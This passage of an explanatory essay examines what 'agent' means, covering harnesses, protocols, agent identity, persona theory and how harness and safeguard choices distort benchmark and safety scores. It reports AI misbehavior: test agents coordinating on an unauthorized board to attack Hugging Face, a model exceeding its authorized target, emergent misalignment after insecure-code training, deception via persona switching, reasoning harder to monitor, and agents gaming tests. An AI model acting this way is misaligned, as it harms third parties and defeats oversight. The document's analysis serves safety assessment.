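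De Macedo counts guardrails, such as a safety filter, as part of the harness and requires that at least one control work without the model's cooperation. A rule that blocks deletion commands at line 6 meets this requirement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves all reasoning to the model and has the harness "not second-guess model outputs". Putting a safety filter in the harness fits badly with this, because the filter second-guesses outputs.

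A safeguard's location matters more than its name because location determines whether it can be replaced, and by whom. If the model learned in training to refuse a request, that tendency is in the weights, and nobody can replace it and keep the same model. A filter in the customer's harness is easy to replace. A filter on the provider's servers is also separate from the weights, but only the provider can replace it, and the customer may not know it exists. The replacement test therefore has to specify who is doing the replacing.

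**Context management supplied by the model's provider.** Suppose a provider stores the conversation and summarizes its older parts before each call to the network, so the customer's program sends only the newest message. Line 9 now runs on the provider's computers, and the customer buys it along with the model, but it still belongs to the harness by function. If the customer switches to another company's model, the summarizer changes too, and any difference in behavior could come from the model or the summarizer.

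Barbaste and colleagues describe a more extreme arrangement, in which a developer puts a whole agent behind the kind of API normally used for a model. The caller sends and receives text but doesn't see the agent running in a loop with its own tools. A product listed as a "model" may therefore keep memories and take actions. One commenter on the neuro-scaffold post was so tired of this ambiguity that they wanted to ban "model" for neural networks in almost all contexts. Saying "network" or "service" when the difference matters is enough.

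### What the protocols settle

Protocols define their terms more strictly, because programs from different companies have to work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced it in 2024. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives each program one of three roles:

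- The host is the application that coordinates everything. It handles the model, user consent, security policies and the combined context.
- A client is a component that the host creates to communicate with exactly one server.
- A server offers tools, data or prompt templates.

A coding assistant connected to a file server and a database server is one host with two clients. The host runs the loop, and a server does the work that line 7 requests.

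The specification uses these terms to assign several duties. The host must obtain consent and enforce security boundaries. It keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the information it needs, without seeing the other servers. The specification can't guarantee that every host fulfills its duties, but if a database server received the user's whole conversation, an investigator would know to start with the host.

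MCP does not define "agent", and its architecture page defines the three roles without using the word. A host can contain a single harness, or several harnesses and a user interface. A server can be a simple function, or it can have its own model and loop. Servers could originally ask the host to run a model call for them, a feature called sampling. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks sampling for removal and advises developers to connect directly to a model provider instead. If developers follow this advice, a server's model calls need not pass through the host, so the host's log may not show them.

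The same revision made MCP "stateless", which is easy to confuse with the statelessness of a model. The Model Context Protocol (2024) was originally a "stateful session protocol". It no longer has sessions, and each request now carries everything needed to interpret it. Servers can still store data between requests. For example, a shopping server could keep a basket and return a reference number, which later tool calls include as an ordinary input. If the harness drops that number when it shortens the transcript, the basket still exists but the model can no longer refer to it.

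Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, covers communication between agents. A client agent sends a task to a remote agent, which publishes an "agent card" describing its skills, its address and how to log in. Each task has an identity and a status, so both sides can follow work that takes hours. These terms identify who requested the work and who accepted it. They don't describe how the remote agent is built, because the protocol is designed to let it keep its model, memory and tools private. The remote agent could be a fixed workflow, and the client would still call it an agent. A company could offer one translation service as a tool through MCP and as an agent through Agent2Agent, without changing how it translates.

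## What counts as one agent: the model, the run or the lasting role?

Suppose a company has an "accounts assistant" that checks invoices and pays suppliers. On Monday the harness starts three runs, one for each batch of invoices, and one of those runs starts two sub-agents to look up old contracts. All five runs call the same model and use the same login. The company has one agent at work on Monday if it counts models, logins or roles, and five if it counts runs. If it switches to another vendor's model on Tuesday, it will have used two models that week but only one accounts assistant.

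Each of these counts is valid. The number of runs matters for the computing bill, and the number of logins matters to whoever controls access to the bank account. Problems arise when someone reports a number of agents without saying what they counted.

### Criteria of identity

A criterion of identity is a rule for deciding whether something is the same thing we dealt with before. People apply at least five such rules to agents.

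| "The same agent" means | What it can survive | What ends or splits it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Same weights | A new conversation or new instructions | Further training of the network |
| Same context | Many model calls within one run | The end of the run, or copying the transcript into two new runs |
| Same persona | A new conversation, and perhaps a new model with a similar character | A change of character, even in the middle of a run |
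| Same account and permissions | A new model or new instructions | Closing the account or changing what it may do |
| Same stored memory | The end of a run or a change of model | Wiping the store or copying it |

Agents can be copied, which raises a question of identity that rarely arises for humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy can include the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation as well. If the company loads Monday's transcript into two new runs, both continue from the same history, and neither has a better claim to be the original. The company can keep its records without deciding which is the original by numbering each new run and noting which run it came from.

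The same paper proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. In its opening story, a fictional future version of Claude starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. If the seventeen pool their information and pursue one goal, they seem to count as one agent under this rule. If each has different information and its own subtask, they could count as seventeen. The rule is appealing because it counts agents by what would explain the instances' behavior, but it is hard to apply to a system whose information changes with every tool result. The paper calls the identity of AI systems an unsolved problem.

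Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, because its answer to "Would that still be you?" depends heavily on which conception of itself someone has given it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that gave models different conceptions of what they are, such as their weights, a single instance or a whole agent with tools. Models with the whole-agent conception approved of an identical deployment replacing them in 75 to 100 percent of responses. They approved of an unrelated replacement in at most 9 percent, except for one model that did so in 50 percent. Four of the five models also objected less often to the deletion of their weights with this conception than when they had learned to identify with their weights.

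### What "about 1,200 agents" means

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

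The investigators counted runs, describing each transcript as coming from "a single agent run". OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Runs of the same model on the same task still counted separately, and some teamed up with what the report calls their "exact duplicates".

There were probably two agents if we count by weights. The investigators attributed the attack almost entirely to instances of these two models, and about 95 percent of those instances were of the research model. The "700 agents" were therefore mostly runs of one network, and they could read each other's messages, so their misbehavior is much weaker evidence about AI models in general than misbehavior by 700 independently built systems would be. But "two models" would also be a poor summary, because it leaves out how many processes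 were working at once.

The share that took part also depends on the comparison group. The 700 that took part were about 58 percent of the runs that used the board. Among the 533 runs that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 were only a small percentage of the total.

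The run that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841. A later run with the same task took a similar name and became its designated successor, so something like a role passed from one run to the next. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and only later learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the successor.

### How training selects a persona

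A persona is the character a model displays in its outputs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out an account of where personas come from, which they and others at Anthropic have found useful. They do not claim that the basic idea is original.

The account begins with pre-training, in which developers train a network to predict how documents continue. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue that story well, the network has to represent what each of them knows and wants. By predicting a vast number of documents, the network learns to simulate many characters, called personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.

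In post-training, developers adjust the network using dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines a character from those the network can already simulate. They distinguish the Assistant, which is the character, from an "AI assistant", which is the whole system that people use.

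For a training example with input x and reply y, the account asks what sort of character would give that reply to that input. If c is a type of character, one can write the idea as Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability the network assigned to that type of character before the example. Suppose it assigns 1 percent to a malicious programmer and 99 percent to a helpful one. When asked for ordinary code, the malicious programmer inserts a security hole half the time, and the helpful one does so one time in a thousand. After one example with a security hole, the probability of the malicious character rises to about 83 percent (0.005 / 0.00599). If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, and the probabilities would hardly change. These numbers are invented, and real training makes many small adjustments to the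 weights, but the example shows why training on the same reply can teach a network different things in different contexts.

Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Betley and others that found this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code for simple tasks went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The broader misbehavior did not appear when the user in the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This is the most persuasive evidence Marks and colleagues offer, because we would expect neither result if the model were merely memorizing a coding habit.

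Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. One team found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehavior, and the same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another team found a direction in several models' internal activity that corresponds to being an assistant. It already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

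The behavioral evidence is weaker. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. These outputs show the influence of human writing, but a model could pick up human phrases without simulating a single coherent character.

Marks and colleagues discuss several observations that seem to count against their theory. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and said no, then yes, and apologized. They suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. That may be right, but if every strange output can be explained as a poor portrayal, very little could refute the theory. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret internal patterns left over from pre-training than those created by post-training, which would bias the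 evidence in the theory's favor. Some patterns appear only after post-training, though one study found that they made up less than 1 percent.

### Are the goals in the persona or in the network?

If a coding assistant pursues a goal, the goal might belong to the Assistant character or to the network that produces it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and don't choose between them.

On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates, including the Assistant. Understanding the Assistant would then be enough to predict what the system will try to do. On the rival "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien monster, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. In that case, a developer could give the Assistant an excellent character and still have a dangerous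 system.

The "router" view falls between these. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever those Games come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know the results, and nobody asks Alice about them, so neither character lies, yet the system misleads its user. An evaluator who checked only whether each character was honest would miss this.

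When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file. This is evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since a network with steady goals of its own might be expected to show them outside chats too. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message reporting a coin flip, where heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. It continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before post-training, the network typically gave both outcomes about equal probability across 50 versions of this test. After post-training, the preference appeared even outside the Assistant's own lines, which could mean that the network has acquired it or that the Assistant's traits affect other text.

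The balance may also change with more training. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so a network can acquire goal-directed behavior without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will create more opportunities for this. But their impression was that the persona account predicted behavior at least as well as before during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

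Even if all the goals belonged to personas, we still wouldn't know how many agents there are. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two options that Beckmann and Butlin compared. One treats each stretch of a conversation in which a persona is active as a separate candidate for a mind. The other groups all the stretches in which the same model displays the same persona into one candidate. A thousand simultaneous chats with Claude would contain at least a thousand candidates on the first option and possibly just one on the second. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary.

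### The accounts assistant gets a new model

A persistent role such as "code reviewer" can continue when the persona behind it changes. Product vocabulary often doesn't distinguish the role from the persona, and neither does the "profile" module in Wang and colleagues' list of components.

In November 2023 Discourse, which makes forum software, began using "AI persona" for a feature that let administrators customize how a model and its tools worked together. In *Renaming AI Persona -> AI Agent*, the employee who had chosen the term proposed replacing it because new customers needed a long explanation before they realized that "personas" were what everyone else called agents. One user asked whether there was only one thing to name, and preferred "configuration". Falco, a staff member, announced in March 2026 that Discourse had made the change. "Agent" is easier to explain to customers, but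 "configuration" better describes what an administrator edits.

When the company replaces the accounts assistant's model on Tuesday, the assistant keeps its name, instructions, stored notes and login, and suppliers still write to the same address. The weights are different, and the persona probably is too, because another developer trained the new model. Even with the same instructions to be polite and cautious, the new model may follow them differently.

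Suppose the instructions include "Flag unusual payments to the finance manager." The old model flagged any invoice with new bank details, but the new one flags only unusually large amounts. The old model also left a note in memory that Harlow Ltd is an approved supplier. It still checked Harlow's bank details each time, but the new model skips the check because of the note. A fraudster who sends a modest invoice in Harlow's name could now get paid, although nobody has changed the instructions or the memory.

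The role has continued, along with its authority and the company's responsibility for it, but its track record doesn't carry over, because two years of correct payments are evidence about the old combination of model, instructions and notes. *This Is So Claude!* describes an account of identity that fits this case well, in which an AI system is the same artifact if it remains equally trustworthy in the same contexts, whatever it is physically made of. On that account, the company can't know whether it still has the same assistant until it has tested the new one. The account is less useful for counting assistants, since the bank still counts two equally reliable assistants with separate logins as two.

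The company should do the re-testing, because only it knows its payment rules and has the old notes. The new model's developer can test general abilities and safeguards, but it has never seen the note about Harlow. If an outside vendor supplies the assistant and chooses its model, the vendor should test the new combination and tell the company before switching. A sensible test would run the new model with the real notes on past invoices and some fraudulent ones, with payments disabled. Until the new model passes, the login should not be able to pay anyone without approval.

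A change of instructions can call for the same care as a change of weights. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, warned that two agents with the same model but different contexts may behave in fundamentally different ways. It said that current systems have no standard way to represent this difference, so an attacker could reuse a trusted agent's identity in an untrusted context.

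### Who holds the login?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approaches identity through credentials, the keys and tokens that a program presents to gain access. In the February 2026 NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Their diagram of a typical system shows the agent fetching tools and data for a separate "reasoning model". The agent in this diagram is therefore the software around the model, which presents the credentials.

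NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post published in August 2026, argues that organizations should treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post criticizes the common practice of giving an agent a person's own password or account. If the accounts assistant logs in as Dana, a clerk, the bank's records will show that Dana made the payment. Long-lived keys have a similar weakness, because anyone who obtains one can use it. NIST also says that many agents exist only briefly and should have short-lived credentials.

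A second post, in October, set out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, that can be traced to whoever launched it. The system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet.

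Industry groups disagree about whether the accounts assistant should keep its identity on Tuesday. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived identity bound to verifiable facts, such as the digital signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would check these before every critical operation, so it would detect a new model at the next check. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that an agent's identity should persist and belong to the organization, while its permissions should be temporary and specific to a task. A persistent identity makes it easier to follow the assistant's history over several years.

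The company can give the role a lasting identifier and each run a temporary one that includes the model version. NIST has not yet published its practice guide, but the guide's aims suggest what the company would need to record to trace a payment to a run and a responsible person.

| What to record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Role and owner | Accounts assistant, finance manager | Who is responsible for the role |
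| Run and parent run | Run 4, a sub-agent of run 2 | Which execution requested the payment |
| Person who launched it | Dana, accounts clerk | On whose behalf it was working |
| Versions | New model, harness 3.2, May instructions | Which combination to re-test |
| Credential and its limits | Ten-minute token for payments up to $2,000 | Whether it had the authority to pay |
| Sources of input | Harlow's invoice and the stored note | What may have influenced the request |
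| Action and approval | $1,900 paid, approved by Dana | What happened and who allowed it |

The parent run matters because Dana may have launched only run 2 and not known that it started another run. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, so a log showing that Dana approved two hundred payments in an hour identifies who clicked but is poor evidence that she checked them.

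## How does loose terminology distort safety assessments?

When the company re-tests its accounts assistant, the result applies to one combination of model, harness, instructions and notes. The same is true of published tests of how dangerous an AI system could be. An evaluator connects a model to a harness, chooses its tools, sets how much it can reason before acting, and leaves the safeguards on or turns them off. All these choices affect the score, but headlines and comparison tables usually list the score under the model's name alone.

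Loose terminology can lead people to underestimate or overestimate risk. A poor harness can hide a dangerous ability that a better one would bring out, while a test without safeguards can reveal an ability that ordinary customers can't use.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI tests. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score combines how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared to first-time human players.

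On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can retain. Before it acts, a reasoning model writes intermediate reasoning that the user doesn't see. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes older messages (compaction).

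In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had explained why these features matter in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Because OpenAI changed both settings at once, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the 25-point gain.

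ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
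| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are 37.2 points apart, but one harness's score is at maximum effort and the other's is at high effort. At equal effort, the difference between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. ARC Prize reports a single run for each score, so the 1.3 points between Astra's high and maximum settings in the Provider Adapter harness may be chance, but the much larger difference between harnesses almost certainly isn't.

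The table also shows that how much extra reasoning helps Astra depends on the harness. Between the worst and best effort settings, the score varies by 45.2 points in the Standard harness and by only 3.2 in the other. Perhaps a model that can't remember its earlier thinking has to make up for it by thinking harder on each move. But effort could also seem unimportant in the other harness because scores close to 100 percent leave little room for improvement. The bottom row is harder to explain, because if "none" means that Astra writes no hidden reasoning, there is nothing to retain, and the 61.5-point difference must come from compaction or something else in the harness.

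Comparisons with human performance also depend on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra, running in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on this result and on "human parity" but does not name the harness.

### How far ahead of Opus 5 is Astra?

The same announcement lists Astra's 99.9 percent beside 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 percent for Sol. A footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, reports that the comparison with Sol spread widely, although Sol's 7.8 percent came from the standard harness. It acknowledges that The Next Web's launch coverage had repeated the two numbers without the caveat.

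The comparison with Opus 5 has the same flaw. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's July 24 score as 30.16 percent but doesn't name the harness. The score almost certainly came from the Standard harness or an earlier version of it, because The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported at the time that official scores excluded outside harnesses, and ARC Prize announced only in September that it would start reporting both conditions.

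Most of the apparent 69.7-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from the difference in harnesses. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort. At that effort, Astra scored 54.8 percent in the Standard harness, 24.6 points ahead of Opus 5, and changing Astra's harness adds the other 45.1 points. Even if we use Astra's best Standard score, its lead over Opus 5 is 32.5 points, still less than the 37.2 points between Astra's own two headline scores.

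The 24.6-point gap is only a rough estimate of the difference between the models. "High" effort at OpenAI need not mean the same amount of reasoning as "high" effort at Anthropic. The official harness may also have worked differently for each company's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raised the possibility that ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available in Claude's. If ARC Prize still used that type of interface for Astra in September, Astra's real lead could be larger.

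Opus 5 scored 100 percent when NVIDIA ran it in another harness, AVO, an agent system with lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. NVIDIA warns that the increase from 30 to 100 doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the games, reasoning setting and evaluation setup were different. The warning is sensible, and it undercuts NVIDIA's own subtitle, which says the project "elevates" Opus 5 from 30 to 100 percent. But the result does show that a system built on Opus 5 can score well above 30 percent on this kind of task. Someone assessing a dangerous ability would need to know that, even without knowing which part of AVO was responsible.

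A high score can also reflect the work of the people who built the harness. The Decoder described a test with Duke University in which an older model, Opus 4.6, used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one, because the strategies built into the harness didn't transfer. Preserving a model's own thoughts is much less help than giving it a person's strategy for the game, so "with a harness" is too vague a label for either.

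### Separating the model from the harness

To separate the two influences, an evaluator has to test at least two models in the same two harnesses. The scores below are invented.

| | Plain harness | Harness with memory | Gain from memory |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Model A | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| B's lead over A | 30 | 10 | |

The model effect is B's lead, which averages 20 points across the two harnesses. The harness effect is the gain from memory, which averages 30 points across the two models. Neither is constant, because memory helps A more than B. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it by subtracting one gain from the other:

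Interaction = (80 − 60) − (70 − 30) = −20

Perhaps B already keeps good notes and needs the extra memory less.

Suppose B's developer publishes B's score of 80 next to A's 30. An analyst who upgrades A's harness before replacing A with B will attribute 40 of the 50 points to the harness and 10 to the model. An analyst who replaces the model first will attribute 30 points to the model and 20 to the harness. Both calculations are right, and they differ because the model and harness interact. A reader who sees only the two published scores can't do either calculation. A reader who sees only one score knows even less, since a model that scores 80 with memory might score 79 or 5 without it.

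Results for OpenAI's two models almost fill a real table of this kind. At maximum effort, OpenAI's settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, and the Provider Adapter harness added 35.9 points to Astra's score on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. The difference of about 11 points could mean that the memory features help Astra more, but it could easily come from the games, because the two sets are not equally hard. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games, yet Sol scored 7.8 percent on them and 13.3 percent on the public ones in the official harness.

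Testing Opus 5 in a Provider Adapter harness would not make its results fully comparable with Astra's either. Anthropic's adapter would use Anthropic's memory features, so the two models would have different harnesses under the same column heading. The table would compare two packages of model and memory features, which might be exactly what a developer choosing between the companies wants, but it wouldn't isolate the difference between the models.

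### What should a test hold fixed?

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends that evaluators compare models using the same settings as its own products, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Both positions are reasonable, but neither harness is fully neutral. The Standard harness applies the same conditions to every model, but it may still lower the scores of models whose training relied on features it lacks.

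ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark. In The Decoder's account of his response to OpenAI, he accepted general settings that are available to all of a company's customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. That policy is more useful for a safety assessment because attackers and customers won't limit themselves to the Standard harness. An assessor therefore needs a score from a strong harness as well as one that is comparable across companies.

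Other researchers have tried to standardize how evaluators run agents. Lassiter and Bent describe one such effort, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2025. Kapoor's team wanted to solve three problems: agent tests were slow and complicated to run, reports of the results ignored how much costs varied with the scaffolding and the amount of text processed, and agents could raise their scores by taking shortcuts instead of doing the intended work. The leaderboard has a common program for running the tests, a regularly updated ranking on several measures, and automated analysis of the agents' logs. It covers nine benchmarks in web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service.

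The common program is an evaluation harness that works with agents built in different frameworks, so it standardizes the test without giving every model the same agent harness. Its scores therefore still reflect the combination of model and scaffolding. Log analysis can reveal whether an agent solved the task or gamed the test, even when both produce the same score.

Even with the harness fixed, results also depend on the choice of tasks. Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but a smaller one on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where it roughly tied with two other models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so training on similar puzzles is one possible explanation. Kamradt told The Decoder that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

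### The same model with and without safeguards

OpenAI's launch announcement includes one complete table, which shows two models under two conditions in an internal test. The models operated a computer on tasks that OpenAI had selected to provoke misbehavior, and lower scores are better. Auto-review is a safeguard in Codex that can deny an agent's actions.

| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review | Reduction in points |
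| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.6 |
| Astra's advantage in points | 19.6 | 2.5 | |

"Sol scored 22 percent" and "Sol scored 4.3 percent" are both true. The 22 percent figure is relevant to a developer who connects Sol to a product without Auto-review, while 4.3 percent is closer to what a Codex customer should expect. Neither figure predicts how often things go wrong in ordinary work, because OpenAI chose tasks intended to cause trouble.

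How much the safeguard helps also depends on the model. Auto-review removed about 80 percent of Sol's bad outcomes but only 25 percent of Astra's, perhaps because Astra already avoids the mistakes Auto-review catches best. Astra has so few bad outcomes that a handful of tasks could change its percentage a lot. Someone who tested Auto-review only with Sol would overestimate how much it helps Astra. Most of the difference between the two models also disappears when both use Auto-review, so a comparison made only under that condition would miss it.

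OpenAI reports scores of 9.5 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5 percent for Opus 5 on the same test, both without extra protections. Comparing these with Astra's 1.8 percent would repeat the mistake in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, because Anthropic's products have their own safeguards, such as the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode.

**Tests of hacking ability** make the issue clearer. With its production safeguards removed, Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 78.5 percent for Sol. The version OpenAI launched refuses advanced requests of this kind. Astra's score is good evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or had access to it without them, but it doesn't mean that a ChatGPT subscriber can get the same help. A refusal in ChatGPT is also no evidence that the model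 lacks the ability.

A model can stay the same while its safeguards change. OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards for GPT-6 Astra through a program called Daybreak, so that defenders can do more of their work with the model. Customers inside and outside the program would then use the same model in systems with different limits, so a safety assessment titled "GPT-6 Astra" would need to specify which system it covered.

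Another of OpenAI's comparisons leaves the conditions unclear. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the company to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI states that condition only for Sol. If Astra also ran without safeguards, the difference is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation. If Astra had safeguards, they could account for some of the difference.

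Some safeguards also depend on properties of the model they monitor. OpenAI uses classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop unauthorized activity. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that included explicit instructions to evade monitoring. A monitor that worked well on Sol may therefore catch less on Astra. After the monitor intervenes, a ChatGPT or Codex user may get a chance to review the action and continue, whereas in the API the task stops.

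Even the model's name may not identify exactly what OpenAI tested. In the announcement, "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, while the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI changed Sol's score on recent software flaws from 5.5 to 11.5 percent after publication. The higher score used a level of reasoning that Sol's customers can't buy, so it may be useful evidence of the model's potential but is a poor description of the product.

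### What users expect

A person who supervises an agent is one of its safeguards but may misunderstand the job. Some participants in the study by Shome and colleagues did not know when they had to take over. Lassiter and Bent report that participants were also unsure what the agents could do, how to write prompts for them and what their own role was.

Loose terminology can make a safety assessment too optimistic. Suppose an evaluator tests a shopping agent with a trained supervisor who always takes over at the payment page. A customer who thinks the agent will stop by itself doesn't provide the same protection, even though the model, harness and permission rules are identical.

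Lassiter and Bent treat the study as evidence that the ambiguity of "agent" influences users' expectations and trust. That is plausible, but the findings they describe don't show that the word caused the confusion. People might be just as unsure about the same program if its vendor called it an assistant. Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly assigned groups the same product under different labels, such as "agent", "assistant" and "asks before buying", and asking what they expect it to do. If the groups gave the same answers, the vendor would do better to change the interface than the name.

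### Unclear words and missing information

Bent argues that without an agreed definition of "agent", researchers build competing benchmarks around their own unstated assumptions, which makes studies harder to evaluate and reproduce. A benchmark for systems that use tools and one for systems that learn from experience may both be called agent benchmarks yet have little in common.

But the confusion over Astra's 99.9 percent came from the name "Astra" and had little to do with the definition of "agent". The name referred to a model in one place and to a model with particular memory features in another. The necessary information was available, since ARC Prize had published the scores at every effort level and OpenAI had added its footnote. Writing "Astra in OpenAI's harness" and "Opus 5 in ARC Prize's harness" in the table itself would probably have prevented much of the misunderstanding.

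Better labels can't supply information that nobody has published. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by The Next Web, found that Astra's system card didn't even give the number of items in a test of how often the model makes things up. A rate of 4.2 percent is much less certain if it comes from 100 items than from 10,000.

Most of the systems in the AI Agent Index had no disclosed formal safety policy, and clearer terminology would not give assessors that missing information. The underlying models of some of these products may have been tested for safety, but the results for Auto-review show that such tests can be a poor guide to the product a customer uses.

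The two problems can also overlap. ARC Prize's page on Opus 5 didn't name a harness, and in July it hardly needed to, because all official scores followed the same approach. The missing label became a problem once the foundation started publishing scores from two harnesses, and it now labels both on its leaderboard. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI similarly suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a published score. One sentence about the reasoning level would have been enough to explain Sol's jump from 5.5 to 11.5 percent.

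## How do laws, regulators and public buyers define agents, and what do the gaps cost?

A vague word in a regulation or purchase contract is harder to correct than a misleading benchmark table, which a footnote can fix. By the time anyone notices the vague word, companies may have taken on duties and public bodies may have spent money.

Suppose a town council in the EU buys a purchasing assistant from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model. The assistant checks stock records, compares suppliers' prices and drafts orders for paper, cleaning products and furniture. Its harness sends an order only after a purchasing officer approves it. Official definitions disagree about what kind of agent this is, but the disagreement often doesn't change what the council must do.

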